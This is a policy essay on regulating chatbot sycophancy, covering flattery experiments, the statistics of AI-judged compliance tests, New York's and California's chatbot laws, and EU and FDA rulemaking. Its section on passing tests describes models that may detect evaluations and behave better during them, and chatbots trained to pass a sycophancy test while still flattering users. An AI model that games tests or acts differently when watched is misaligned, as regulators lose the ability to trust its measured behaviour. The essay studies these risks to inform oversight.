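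| Experiment | Participants | Belief of being in the right, with the sycophantic reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

In the live chat, the changes were about one point and half a point on seven-point scales. Participants who had received a disapproving reply were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person: 75% did so, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering reply.

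A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to these effects, so a rule that made chatbots sound more neutral would probably do little to reduce them. Believing that an AI had written the reply did not protect participants either, although they trusted it less. Most of the early state laws require notices that a chatbot is not human, so these notices are unlikely to protect people from its flattery.

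The "dependence" in the paper's title is less well established. Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the same source for advice. They stated this intention after one session, and the experiments did not follow anyone long enough to see a habit form. The average participant was 38, so the results are also only indirect evidence about the minors New York wants to protect.

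The comparison also lacked a group that made up their minds without AI. Every participant received either approval or disapproval, so some of the difference may come from a critical reply making people more apologetic than they would have been alone. Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without a chatbot. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, then made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give away. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse.

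When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, it lost most of this benefit but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot did. Participants also liked this version slightly less, which casts some doubt on the idea that users always reward flattery.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A person deciding how to invest can learn something useful from a biased adviser, whereas a person describing a quarrel supplies all the facts and may get back only approval. In both studies, more sycophantic advice had worse effects than less sycophantic advice. That is a reason to reduce sycophancy, but neither study shows whether a legal limit should be 5% or 2%, or how months of mild flattery affect a 14-year-old.

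### Sixty sycophantic conversations in a thousand

Suppose a law sets the limit at 5%. An inspector runs 1,000 test conversations with a chatbot, and a judge marks 60 of them as sycophantic. The measured rate is 6%, so the company appears to have broken the law. But another 1,000 conversations would give a somewhat different count. The usual 95% confidence interval is

0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) = 0.06 ± 0.015

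or about 4.5% to 7.5%. Because 5% lies inside this interval, the inspector cannot confidently say that the true rate is above the limit. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce 60 or more sycophantic conversations in about 9% of such tests.

The verdict then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the state must show that the rate exceeds 5%, it needs at least 66 sycophantic conversations in 1,000. If the company must show that it complies, it can have no more than 38. A company with 39 to 65 (3.9% to 6.5%) would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. A larger test narrows this range of rates and costs little. With 2,200 conversations, a measured rate of 6% would put the whole confidence interval just above the limit.

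Human experts are too slow to read thousands of conversations, so researchers usually have an AI model judge them. If the model is biased, a bigger test does not correct the bias. Tang and colleagues' judge agreed with a human on 88% of a sample of 100 replies, and in *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) the figure was 86.4% for a sample of 500. Even small errors matter when most conversations contain no sycophancy.

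If 45 of the 1,000 conversations are truly sycophantic, the company is within the limit, but it could still fail the test. A strict judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 955 would flag about 60 (40.5 + 19.1), so the company would fail. A lenient judge that catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.5% would flag about 36 (31.5 + 4.8), so the company would pass. These judges are about as accurate as real ones. On a sample that is half sycophantic, like the one Tang and colleagues used, the strict judge would agree with a human 94% of the time and the lenient one 85%.

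Real judges differ in the same way. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) had two AI judges score the same replies from a chatbot that had been told to avoid sycophancy, and their average scores were 0.046 and 0.146. The judges almost always agreed about which replies were worse, with a correlation of 0.95. They would be equally useful for ranking chatbots, but a fixed legal limit depends on the absolute score being right. Regulators could name one judge and measure its errors against a panel of people. They would have to repeat this whenever the judge changed, and AI judges do not stay available indefinitely. Conlon and Schwardmann had to switch to a newer model during their project because the first had become unavailable.

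The choice of test conversations can change the result just as much. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Suppose another chatbot is sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 3% of all others. Its overall rate is 4.1% if relationships make up 5% of the test conversations, and 6.3% if they make up 15%.

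| Change to the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge replaced by lenient judge (invented figures) | 6.0%, fails | 3.6%, passes |
| Relationship conversations raised from 5% to 15% of the test (partly invented) | 4.1%, passes | 6.3%, fails |
| GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes, 5 turns lengthened to 10 (Tang and colleagues) | 0%, passes | 10%, fails |

The wording of prompts also affects how sycophantic a model appears. Huang and colleagues presented the same personal situations in eight ways to nine older models. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic, while a request for independent judgment tended to make them less so. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which turning an assertion into a question substantially changed the measured rate of sycophancy. A company could therefore probably get the score it wanted if it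 were allowed to select the test prompts.

Measuring sycophancy can still be useful. A car's measured emissions also depend on speed, temperature and load, so regulators write the test procedure into the rule. A sycophancy rule would similarly have to specify the mix of topics, the length of the conversations, the judge and the burden of proof. Ideally, the topics and lengths would reflect how people really use chatbots.

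### New York's ban without a definition

S9051B, New York's ban on flattering minors, does not specify a test for flattery or a numerical limit. Read literally, it is an outcome-based standard that allows no flattery.

Business groups objected that the bill would apply to ordinary encouragement. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors*, written about an earlier draft, gives the example of an AI tutor that says, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The Council was objecting to the paragraph on a chatbot's personal opinions and did not discuss the one on flattery, but the tutor's sentence could fall under both. The Council also complained that the bill had no exemption for educational tools and gave companies no chance to correct a breach before paying a penalty, and the enacted text does not add either provision.

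The example is a weaker objection to the ban on flattery. Flattery ordinarily means insincere or undeserved praise, so a tutor that congratulates a pupil on a correct answer is not flattering her. A court could read the word that way and allow most encouragement. But the company would still have to guess whether its tutor could praise a discouraged child for a mediocre answer, and the experts in Ye's survey could not agree on much easier questions.

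A company could challenge the paragraph as too vague. American courts can refuse to enforce a law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids or that lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. They tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, but less where a law restricts speech. The attorney general could largely answer this objection by issuing a regulation that defines flattery. The regulation could, for example, adopt a published test and treat a chatbot that passes it as compliant.

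A definition would not settle the free-speech objection and could strengthen it by making clear which messages the state forbids. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the state must usually show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court applied that test in 2011 when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. New York could reply that it is regulating the design of a product, or that a chatbot's output is nobody's speech. A federal judge in Florida gave the second argument some support in May 2025 when she declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech. Other courts do not have to follow her decision.

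Governor Hochul evidently takes such constitutional risks seriously. About three weeks after signing S9051B, she vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she thought the bill would reach artistic and expressive content and might be unconstitutional. S9051B is narrower because it mainly protects minors, but it restricts what a chatbot may say, while the vetoed bill only required a warning. If a court struck down S9051B's paragraph on flattery, the severability clause in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) would keep the other eleven paragraphs in force.

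Supporters reply that the danger comes from the whole relationship. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* argues that emotional mirroring, "persistent validation" and constant availability speed up a child's attachment to a chatbot and can displace real relationships. It adds that general assistants can do this too, not just companion chatbots, because a child who starts with homework may move on to personal troubles. Levy reported that Jim Steyer, who runs the group, called the final law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

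This is a reasonable case for limiting how often a chatbot validates a child. It is a much weaker case for banning each flattering reply, since one undeserved compliment does not make anyone dependent. The group's fact sheet described a narrower rule against putting validation or engagement ahead of safety. A limit on the overall rate would fit the supporters' argument better than the text the legislature passed, and would remove the tutor's worry about a single kind remark.

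### Passing the test without changing the behaviour

Once a test decides whether a company may sell its product, the company will train the product to pass it. Coglianese compares this to "teaching to the test", where a firm meets the letter of the standard in whatever way suits it best. A developer could fine-tune a chatbot on thousands of arguments about false facts so that it passes a test like SPINE, but leave the chatbot as ready as before to tell a user that he was right to stop speaking to his sister. Ye and colleagues think that training against open factual pressure may already have had this effect.

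Volkswagen had to write special software to recognise a test, but a language model may learn to do so without anybody intending it, because test prompts often look artificial and developers train models on large amounts of text about testing. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, its measured rate of sycophancy will be too low, even if the company has done nothing dishonest. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for this problem in their study and concluded that it did not explain their results.

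The remedy in Volkswagen's case was to measure cars on the road. The equivalent for chatbots is to compare the test result with the rate of sycophancy in a sample of real conversations. A large gap would show that the test no longer reflected normal behaviour, whatever the reason. Companies already collect some such figures, but they choose what to count. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for publishing selected figures on users' mental health while warning that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". It recommended independent audits that government agencies conduct or can at least review.

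A narrow limit can also cause new harm. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Coglianese recounts that adults struggled with them too, and some left the bottles open, which put children at greater risk. The easiest way to make a chatbot less sycophantic is to make it disagree more. A chatbot that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test that measured only how often it gave way, but it would be useless to a patient who had correctly spotted its mistake. The standard therefore needs a second measure, such as how often the chatbot accepts a valid correction. Improving on one measure does not guarantee improving on the other. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, larger models gave way less often but were not reliably better at correcting their own errors.

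Responsibility is easier to trace for sycophancy than for a leaking wall, because the company still controls the chatbot after selling access to it. Tracing it gets more complicated when one company builds an app on another's model. New York puts the duty on the operator that provides the chatbot to users. That operator can rewrite the system prompt but usually cannot retrain the underlying model.

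### Licensed private regulators

Governments may lack the staff to maintain such tests. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that they draw on the expertise of private regulators. A government would set the outcome, for example a maximum rate of sycophancy, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Every developer would have to hire one of them and follow its rules. The regulators would compete for business, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

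This approach could adapt quickly to new models. A private regulator could pay for scarce technical staff and revise its tests after every major release, without any change to the outcome the statute requires. Competition among private regulators might also produce better tests than a single agency would.

It could just as easily produce more lenient ones, since developers would choose and pay their own regulators. In the earlier example, a private regulator that used the lenient judge would report 3.6%, and a competitor that used the strict one would report 6%. Most developers would prefer the first regulator. Credit-rating agencies, paid by the banks whose products they rated, gave high grades to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. New Zealand licensed private firms to certify buildings under its performance-based code, and they approved some that leaked.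 In the chatbot market, a handful of developers would provide most of a private regulator's income, so it could hardly afford to lose one.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes. To do that, the government would need a measure of sycophancy that the private regulators do not control. Hadfield and Clark's scheme could share out the testing, but it would therefore still need an agreed definition of sycophancy and an independent sample of conversations.

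Where a government cannot yet measure a result well, it can regulate how a company manages the risk. *Management-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Lazer, describes rules that make firms plan how to reach a public goal but let them decide most of the plan's content, as some food-safety rules do. California's SB 1119, with its risk assessments and audits, is close to this model. But a company can write an excellent plan and still sell a flattering chatbot. A legislature could reduce that risk by also making every large company run the same published test and report the results, without penalties at first. After a year or two, regulators would know what rates are normal and how much the scores vary between judges. They would need to know both before setting a limit of 5% or any other figure.

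## Can agencies write and revise technical rules quickly enough?

A legislature can decide which harm to prevent and leave an agency or official to write the details and later revise them without a new statute. This should suit a product that changes every few weeks, but the record so far is mixed. China's internet regulator took 200 days to turn a draft rule on human-like chatbots into binding law. New York's attorney general needed 25 months to write one set of rules on age checks, and European standards bodies took 41 months to publish the first standard requested for the AI Act.

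### What New York's attorney general can add

S9051B, New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors, gives the attorney general rulemaking power in two places. Paragraph (h) bans any other design feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, once she has identified it in a regulation. Section 1803 lets her make any rules "necessary to effectuate and enforce" the law.

Suppose a chatbot messages a teenager every evening to ask what she had for dinner. The question is not about her emotions, so the listed features might not cover it. But a daily message could simulate friendship, and the attorney general could ban it under paragraph (h) without asking the legislature. The attorney general probably could not ban a counter that rewards the teenager for using the chatbot 30 days in a row, because the counter, though it may be habit-forming, does not simulate a relationship or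 deceive anyone.

Paragraph (h) lets the attorney general add features to the list but not remove them. If the ban on flattery proves unworkable, only the legislature can repeal it. The attorney general could use section 1803 to define flattery, which would answer many of the questions companies have raised about tutors that encourage students. Her definition would have to stay close to the word's ordinary meaning, because a court can strike down a regulation that contradicts its statute.

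New York's courts also stop officials from making policy choices that belong to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking for this reason. A rule defining flattery should be fairly safe, since the legislature has already decided to ban flattery, but an ambitious use of paragraph (h) would be riskier.

The attorney general had apparently not proposed any rules under S9051B by mid-November 2026. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that on 17 November she announced a unit for AI safety and enforcement, which was still hiring. It also reports that her office expects S9051B to take effect in June 2027, although the bill's text says 1 January. The dates may differ because New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature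 will amend it the following year. The June date is credible because her office will enforce the law.

A January start would leave almost no time to write rules. The law authorises them immediately, but New York normally requires at least 60 days of public comment on a proposed rule, and the governor signed the law only 65 days before 1 January. The attorney general could issue an emergency rule without waiting for comments, but it would expire after 90 days unless she renewed it.

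### The same office's last set of rules

The SAFE for Kids Act is the best guide to how quickly New York's attorney general writes rules. The Act restricts algorithmic feeds and night-time notifications for minors on social media. Governor Hochul signed it in June 2024 and left the rules on age checks to the attorney general (Vielkind, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, 2026). The final rules came out on 28 July 2026 and take effect on 25 January 2027 (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, 2026).

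| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, including an early request for comments | 20 June 2024 to 15 September 2025 | 452 |
| Public comment on the proposal | 15 September to 1 December 2025 | 77 |
| Revision | 1 December 2025 to 28 July 2026 | 239 |
| Compliance | 28 July 2026 to 25 January 2027 | 181 |
| Total | | 949 |

A company that updated its model's personality every ten weeks, OpenAI's earlier pace, would make 13 updates in the time the rulemaking took. Almost half of that time was spent preparing a proposal, before the formal comment period began.

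Flattery may take longer to define than an age check, because no company sells an agreed test for it. Companies already sell age checks, and an executive at one of them told Vielkind that it was relatively easy to establish whether someone is over 18. However, the attorney general would have a narrower task and could adopt a test that researchers have already published.

The earlier rules will save her some work, because S9051B accepts any age-check method that the SAFE for Kids rules permit. If S9051B starts on 1 January, its temporary age-check requirements will matter for only 24 days, until the SAFE for Kids rules take effect. If it starts in June, companies may never need the temporary requirements.

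A lawsuit could undo this advantage. NetChoice's *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* points out that courts have overturned similar laws in other states. If a judge blocked the age-check rules, the temporary requirements in S9051B would presumably apply again. This fallback, which few laws have, means the ban can take effect even if the rules are delayed.

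### Why California wrote the details itself

California's legislature at first planned to leave much of SB 1119, its second law on companion chatbots, to the state attorney general. In April 2026 the bill gave the attorney general until 1 January 2028 to adopt rules for independent audits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), those rules would have set out who could be an auditor, how auditors would check compliance and what they had to report. Companies would have had their first audit within 180 days of the rules, then one every year. The plan was still in the bill in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

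The signed text, published by CalMatters (2026), does not require anyone to write audit rules. A company whose chatbot is already available must have its first audit by 1 January 2029 and later ones usually every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably covers most smaller companion apps. The legislature also dropped the attorney general's annual public report and a plan to give researchers access to anonymised audit data.

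Cost may have been one reason. In *Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned of "significant costs" for writing the rules and "major costs" every year for the public report. Business groups also opposed the bill as too prescriptive.

It is unclear which version would have produced audits sooner. If the attorney general had met his deadline, the first audits would have been due by the end of June 2028, six months earlier than under the signed law. If he had taken as long as New York's attorney general did with age checks, he would have finished in October 2028, and the audits would have been due in April 2029.

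The legislature also changed what the law covers. The July version required companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies, and it defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires mainly to keep the user engaged. The signed text requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Such praise is easier to recognise in a transcript, but the new wording no longer clearly covers a chatbot that calmly agrees with a teenager's false belief. The text also doesn't direct any official to say how much praise is excessive, so two auditors could apply different tests to the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions.

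The statute now fixes other details. A child's session with a chatbot may last one hour by default, and the daily limit is two hours. If researchers find that these limits are too generous or too strict, the legislature will have to pass another law to change them.

### Does procedure slow agencies down?

American federal agencies often take years to write an important rule. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. The quickest took one year and the slowest nearly 14. In 2012 the GAO found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had taken an average of more than seven years to issue each of 58 significant safety standards. A chatbot updated every ten weeks would change about 20 times in four years and 36 times in seven.

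Many lawyers blame procedural requirements for ossification, the slowing of agency rulemaking. The researchers Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this claim on large numbers of rules and found little support for it. Agencies finished most rules fairly quickly, and rules subject to extra procedures tended to be finished faster. The law professor Richard Pierce replied that ossification affects important and contested rules, and that the effect is hidden when these are counted with thousands of routine ones.

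An example illustrates Pierce's objection. If an agency takes one year to write each of 95 routine rules and six years to write each of five contested ones, its average is only 15 months, which is no use to someone waiting for a contested rule. A federal rule on flattery would almost certainly be contested, so the GAO's figures are probably the better guide to it, even though they come from a small and unrepresentative group.

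The Federal Trade Commission offers a closer test, because it writes some rules under ordinary procedures and others under a 1975 law that adds further steps. Jeffrey Lubbers, another law professor, found that rules took about five and a half years under the 1975 law but less than a year under ordinary procedures. This comparison makes ordinary procedures look a little faster than they are, because Congress had usually given the agency a specific task and a deadline for those rules. The agency's revision of its children's privacy rule took six years under ordinary procedures. The extra steps do seem to cause delay, but an agency can be slow without them if it has no deadline.

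### What *Loper Bright* changed

From 1984, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference after the case that established it. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still consider the agency's view.

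*Loper Bright* probably makes it harder to revise rules than to write them. Under *Chevron*, an agency could adopt a new reading of a statute when circumstances changed, if the new reading was also reasonable. Now a court's reading is final unless Congress amends the statute. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, put broadband providers under strict rules in 2015, withdrew the rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In January 2025 an appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to hold that the statute did not permit the strict rules.

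Critics of *Chevron* welcome this stability, and broadband companies had good reason to complain about rules that changed with each president. But a chatbot regulator may need to change its reading of the statute when the product changes, and a court's fixed interpretation would prevent that too.

Congress can avoid much of the problem by writing laws that tell an agency to define key terms. If it banned "manipulative chatbots" and added nothing more, a judge would decide whether flattery counts as manipulation, and the answer would bind the agency from then on. If Congress instead told the Federal Trade Commission to define manipulative design by rule and revisit the definition every two years, a judge would mainly check that the agency had stayed within its power and given good reasons. The Supreme Court expressly recognised in *Loper Bright* that Congress may delegate in this way.

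The decision concerns federal agencies, so it does not govern how New York's courts read S9051B. The decision would matter if Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one.

### The AI Act's missing standards

The EU delegated much of the AI Act's technical detail to private standards bodies. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and European standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

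| Event | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Commission requests standards | May 2023 | 25 |
| EU publishes the Act | July 2024 | 39 |
| Standards bodies miss their first deadline | April 2025 | 48 |
| They miss the extended deadline | August 2025 | 52 |
| Original start of most high-risk duties | August 2026 | 64 |
| First harmonised standard appears | October 2026 | 66 |
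| New start for high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2027 | 80 |
| New start for AI in regulated products such as machinery | August 2028 | 88 |

The first standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work. The others were still being prepared in October 2026. Standards committees work largely by consensus among national delegations, which takes time even when the subject is familiar. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, agreed to shorten their usual procedure for the most delayed drafts.

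Legislators then postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the missing standards as one reason. The postponement is fair to companies, which would otherwise have had to obey broad requirements without knowing how to meet them. But it also means that delays by private committees have postponed protections that elected legislators had already approved.

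The EU could instead have used Article 41 of the Act, which lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver on time. Writing these would also have taken time, and the Commission lacks some of the committees' expertise. New York's approach to age checks was simpler because its statute sets temporary requirements that apply whenever the detailed rules are missing.

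The same regulation also added prohibitions to the Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission cannot add prohibitions by itself, so adding them required a new law. New York's attorney general could ban a comparable chatbot feature by regulation if it involved companionship or deception.

### A code of practice in nine months

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models took much less time. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 and the final text appeared 283 days later, on 10 July 2025, which was still more than two months after the Act's deadline. Independent experts led the work and published three drafts, on which nearly a thousand participants could comment. The experts probably finished much sooner than the standards committees mainly because they did not need national delegations to agree on every clause.

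The code also has less legal force. Companies choose whether to sign it, and Meta refused. Signing helps a company show that it meets its duties, but only following a harmonised standard gives it a presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. It treats both a model's capabilities and its propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, as possible sources of risk. A company that signs must identify serious risks, test the model for them, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and report to the Commission's AI Office.

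Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to sycophancy, but the code describes it mainly as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot's praise for a lonely user's bad business plan does not fit that description. Companies must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health, so a cautious company could test for sycophancy under that heading. However, the code sets no limit on sycophancy and no standard test for it. The chapter would usually not apply to a small companion app.

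The Commission could close part of this gap without new legislation by having sycophancy named in the next version of the code as a propensity to test for. That might take less than a year if the drafters worked at the same pace as before. The new version would then need the companies' signatures.

### Codes and powers in Australia, Britain and China

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations write codes and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, decides whether to register them. If she finds a draft inadequate, she can impose her own standard. In July 2024 she asked for codes on material unsuitable for children, and those that apply to companion chatbots took effect in March 2026. Companies whose chatbots can produce sexual material or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must keep children from seeing it. Serious breaches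 can cost a company up to A$49.5 million.

That took 20 months, while New York will have needed about 11 to pass S9051B and bring it into force if the January date holds. Australia took longer even though its 2021 Act already covered online services broadly enough to include products that barely existed when Parliament passed it. However, the Act's codes deal with harmful material, which does not include compliments. The Commissioner can update the codes as often as she likes, but she probably cannot use them to restrict flattery unless Parliament widens her power.

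Ofcom has said that Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, so the Act may not cover a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time. In February 2026 Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The government also sought powers to restrict children's use of chatbots through secondary legislation, which ministers draft and Parliament approves without passing a full Act.

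Such powers could shorten the enactment stage from years to months, but only if ministers use them. The Treasury already had the power to regulate buy-now-pay-later lending and still took 53 months to do it. A statutory deadline would be a useful addition to any new power over chatbots.

China's internet regulator took 200 days to bring its measures on human-like AI from draft into effect, and accepted comments for about 30 of those days. Its 2023 rules on generative AI took even less time, at 126 days.

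Public comments can influence rules in China. The 2023 draft would have required all generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The regulator can correct a bad rule as quickly as it wrote it, but nobody outside the government can force it to. It need not answer objections in detail, and Chinese courts do not hear lawsuits against a general rule of this kind. If the ban on catering excessively to users turns out to cover ordinary kindness, a company can only ask the regulator to interpret it leniently.

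| Rules | Start and end of the count | Time | Binding? | Restrict flattery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on human-like AI | Draft to effect | under 7 months | Yes | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Start of drafting to final text | 9 months | No | Not expressly |
| Australia's codes | Request to effect | 20 months | Yes | No |
| New York's SAFE for Kids rules | Signature of the Act to effect of the rules | 31 months | Yes | No |
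| First AI Act standard | Request to publication | 41 months | No, but brings a presumption of compliance | No |

The counts begin at different points, so small differences mean little. The Chinese figure, for example, leaves out the time officials spent preparing the draft. Even so, the two quickest processes each avoided a source of delay that the others face, since China's regulator did not have to defend its rule in court and the European experts were writing commitments that companies could decline.

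### Who should write the details?

Agencies usually know more about AI than legislators, who have to deal with every other subject too. The common objection that agencies know too little still has some force in New York, where one new unit will handle AI safety, digital scams and privacy. *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* (Winecoff, 2026) lists the questions that remain after a legislature has ordered age checks, such as how the systems should work and how to measure their performance. Flattery by AI models raises similar questions, and an office that receives complaints and can hire specialists is better placed to answer them than a committee that meets for part of the year.

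Industry may also gain too much influence over the rules. It supplies most of the expertise for technical standards, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the AI Act's main standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Australia goes further and asks industry to write the first draft, but the Commissioner can reject it and impose her own, which gives companies a reason to write something acceptable.

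Ordinary legislation is open to the same influence. According to the California Assembly committee, OpenAI and Common Sense Media began a ballot measure on chatbots in early 2026 and halted it after other child safety groups criticised its content and how the two organisations had proposed it. SB 1119 then built on the measure's framework. OpenAI therefore helped shape the starting point of a law that now regulates the company, although legislators changed the text many times afterwards.

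The objection about democratic control is harder to answer. In New York, the attorney general's office helped develop S9051, can add to its list of banned features and will sue companies that offer them. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the attorney general's new AI unit will help develop policy as well as enforce the law. One office will have unusual influence over how companies may design chatbot conversations.

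Several checks limit that influence. Voters elect the attorney general, companies and parents can comment on her proposals, courts can strike down her rules and the legislature can overrule her. Legislation does not guarantee close public attention either. Bot Mutiny points out that the governor's press release on S9051B summarised six groups of banned features but did not mention flattery.

Officials may also decide the details with even less public involvement if nobody writes rules. Winecoff reports that in August 2026, Meta and a group of states agreed on detailed age-check requirements to settle a lawsuit. Negotiators can reach a settlement without a public comment period, and it binds only the companies that sign.

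A sensible division would have the legislature make the basic choices, such as whether to restrict flattery of adults as well as children. The agency would decide how many test conversations to run, which judge to use and when to replace an outdated test. Legislators could also set a deadline for the agency to publish the first version of the rules, and write a simple default into the law that applies if the agency is late.

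### Using AI to write and check rules

Some governments hope that AI will speed up the process. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The British government tested an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool sorted them into themes much as officials did.

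Drafting and revision took 691 of the 949 days in the SAFE for Kids timetable. If AI had halved the time for both, the rules would have taken about 600 days, long enough for eight chatbot updates instead of 13. The public would still have needed time to comment and companies time to comply. The saving could be much smaller, because officials probably spent more of those 691 days deciding what the rules should require than writing the text.

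AI also makes it easier to obstruct a consultation. In 2021 the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a federal broadband proposal were fake. Many repeated the same few texts, which made them easier to detect. A language model can now write a different letter for each invented person, and an agency that uses a model to summarise the letters may overestimate public support for one side.

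An agency that uses AI to draft a rule still has to understand the rule, because American courts can overturn it if the agency fails to explain its choices or ignores an important objection. Using AI might save six months of drafting, but officials may lose several years in court if they cannot defend the result.

AI may be more useful for checking compliance. On the day a company releases a new version of a chatbot, a regulator could have one model hold thousands of test conversations with it and another judge the replies. The regulator would learn about a sudden rise in flattery within a day, without waiting for complaints. But it might have to rent the judging model from a company it regulates, unless it used an open model it could run itself.

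Companies could use similar tools to reduce the cost of obeying the law. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose that legislatures pass some rules early but have them take effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. Companies would then have little reason to complain about the burden, and the legislature would already have passed the rules when the tools were ready. For sycophancy the delay could be short, since developers already use AI models to test their chatbots for it, though officials would still have to choose the test.

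## How can a rule apply to a model that changes after approval?

A sycophancy score applies only to the tested version of a chatbot. The next day the company may retrain the model, reword its system prompt or change how it uses memories of past conversations, all without renaming the product. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, kept the name GPT-4o. Regulators of medical devices and cars have faced a similar problem with software, and some now approve planned changes in advance or inspect how companies manage updates. Advance approval could work for small changes to a chatbot's tone but would be much harder to apply when a company replaces the whole model.

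### Approving changes in advance

American medical device regulation assumes that a device will stay largely the same after approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A company that makes an important change generally has to apply again. This works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker can improve by retraining it on new scans.

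In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan as a way around this problem. The plan lists changes that a company expects to make later, and the FDA reviews it with the device. Congress gave such plans a clear legal basis in 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company that follows its approved plan can release a planned change without a new application. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for device makers, explains the three parts of a plan.

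- The description of modifications lists each planned change and says whether the company will make it by hand or the software will make it automatically.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass mark for each test in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

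One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the company retrain the software to work faster, as long as it still finds enough cancers and does not raise too many false alarms. The company can immediately release a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate. If it also wants to change the dose of the drug used with the system, it must apply again, because the plan does not cover doses.

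A company usually needs a new application for any important change that the plan doesn't list, and for a listed change that fails its test. It also needs one to alter the plan itself. Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA advises companies to list only a few specific changes that they can test.

### Few plans and little evidence

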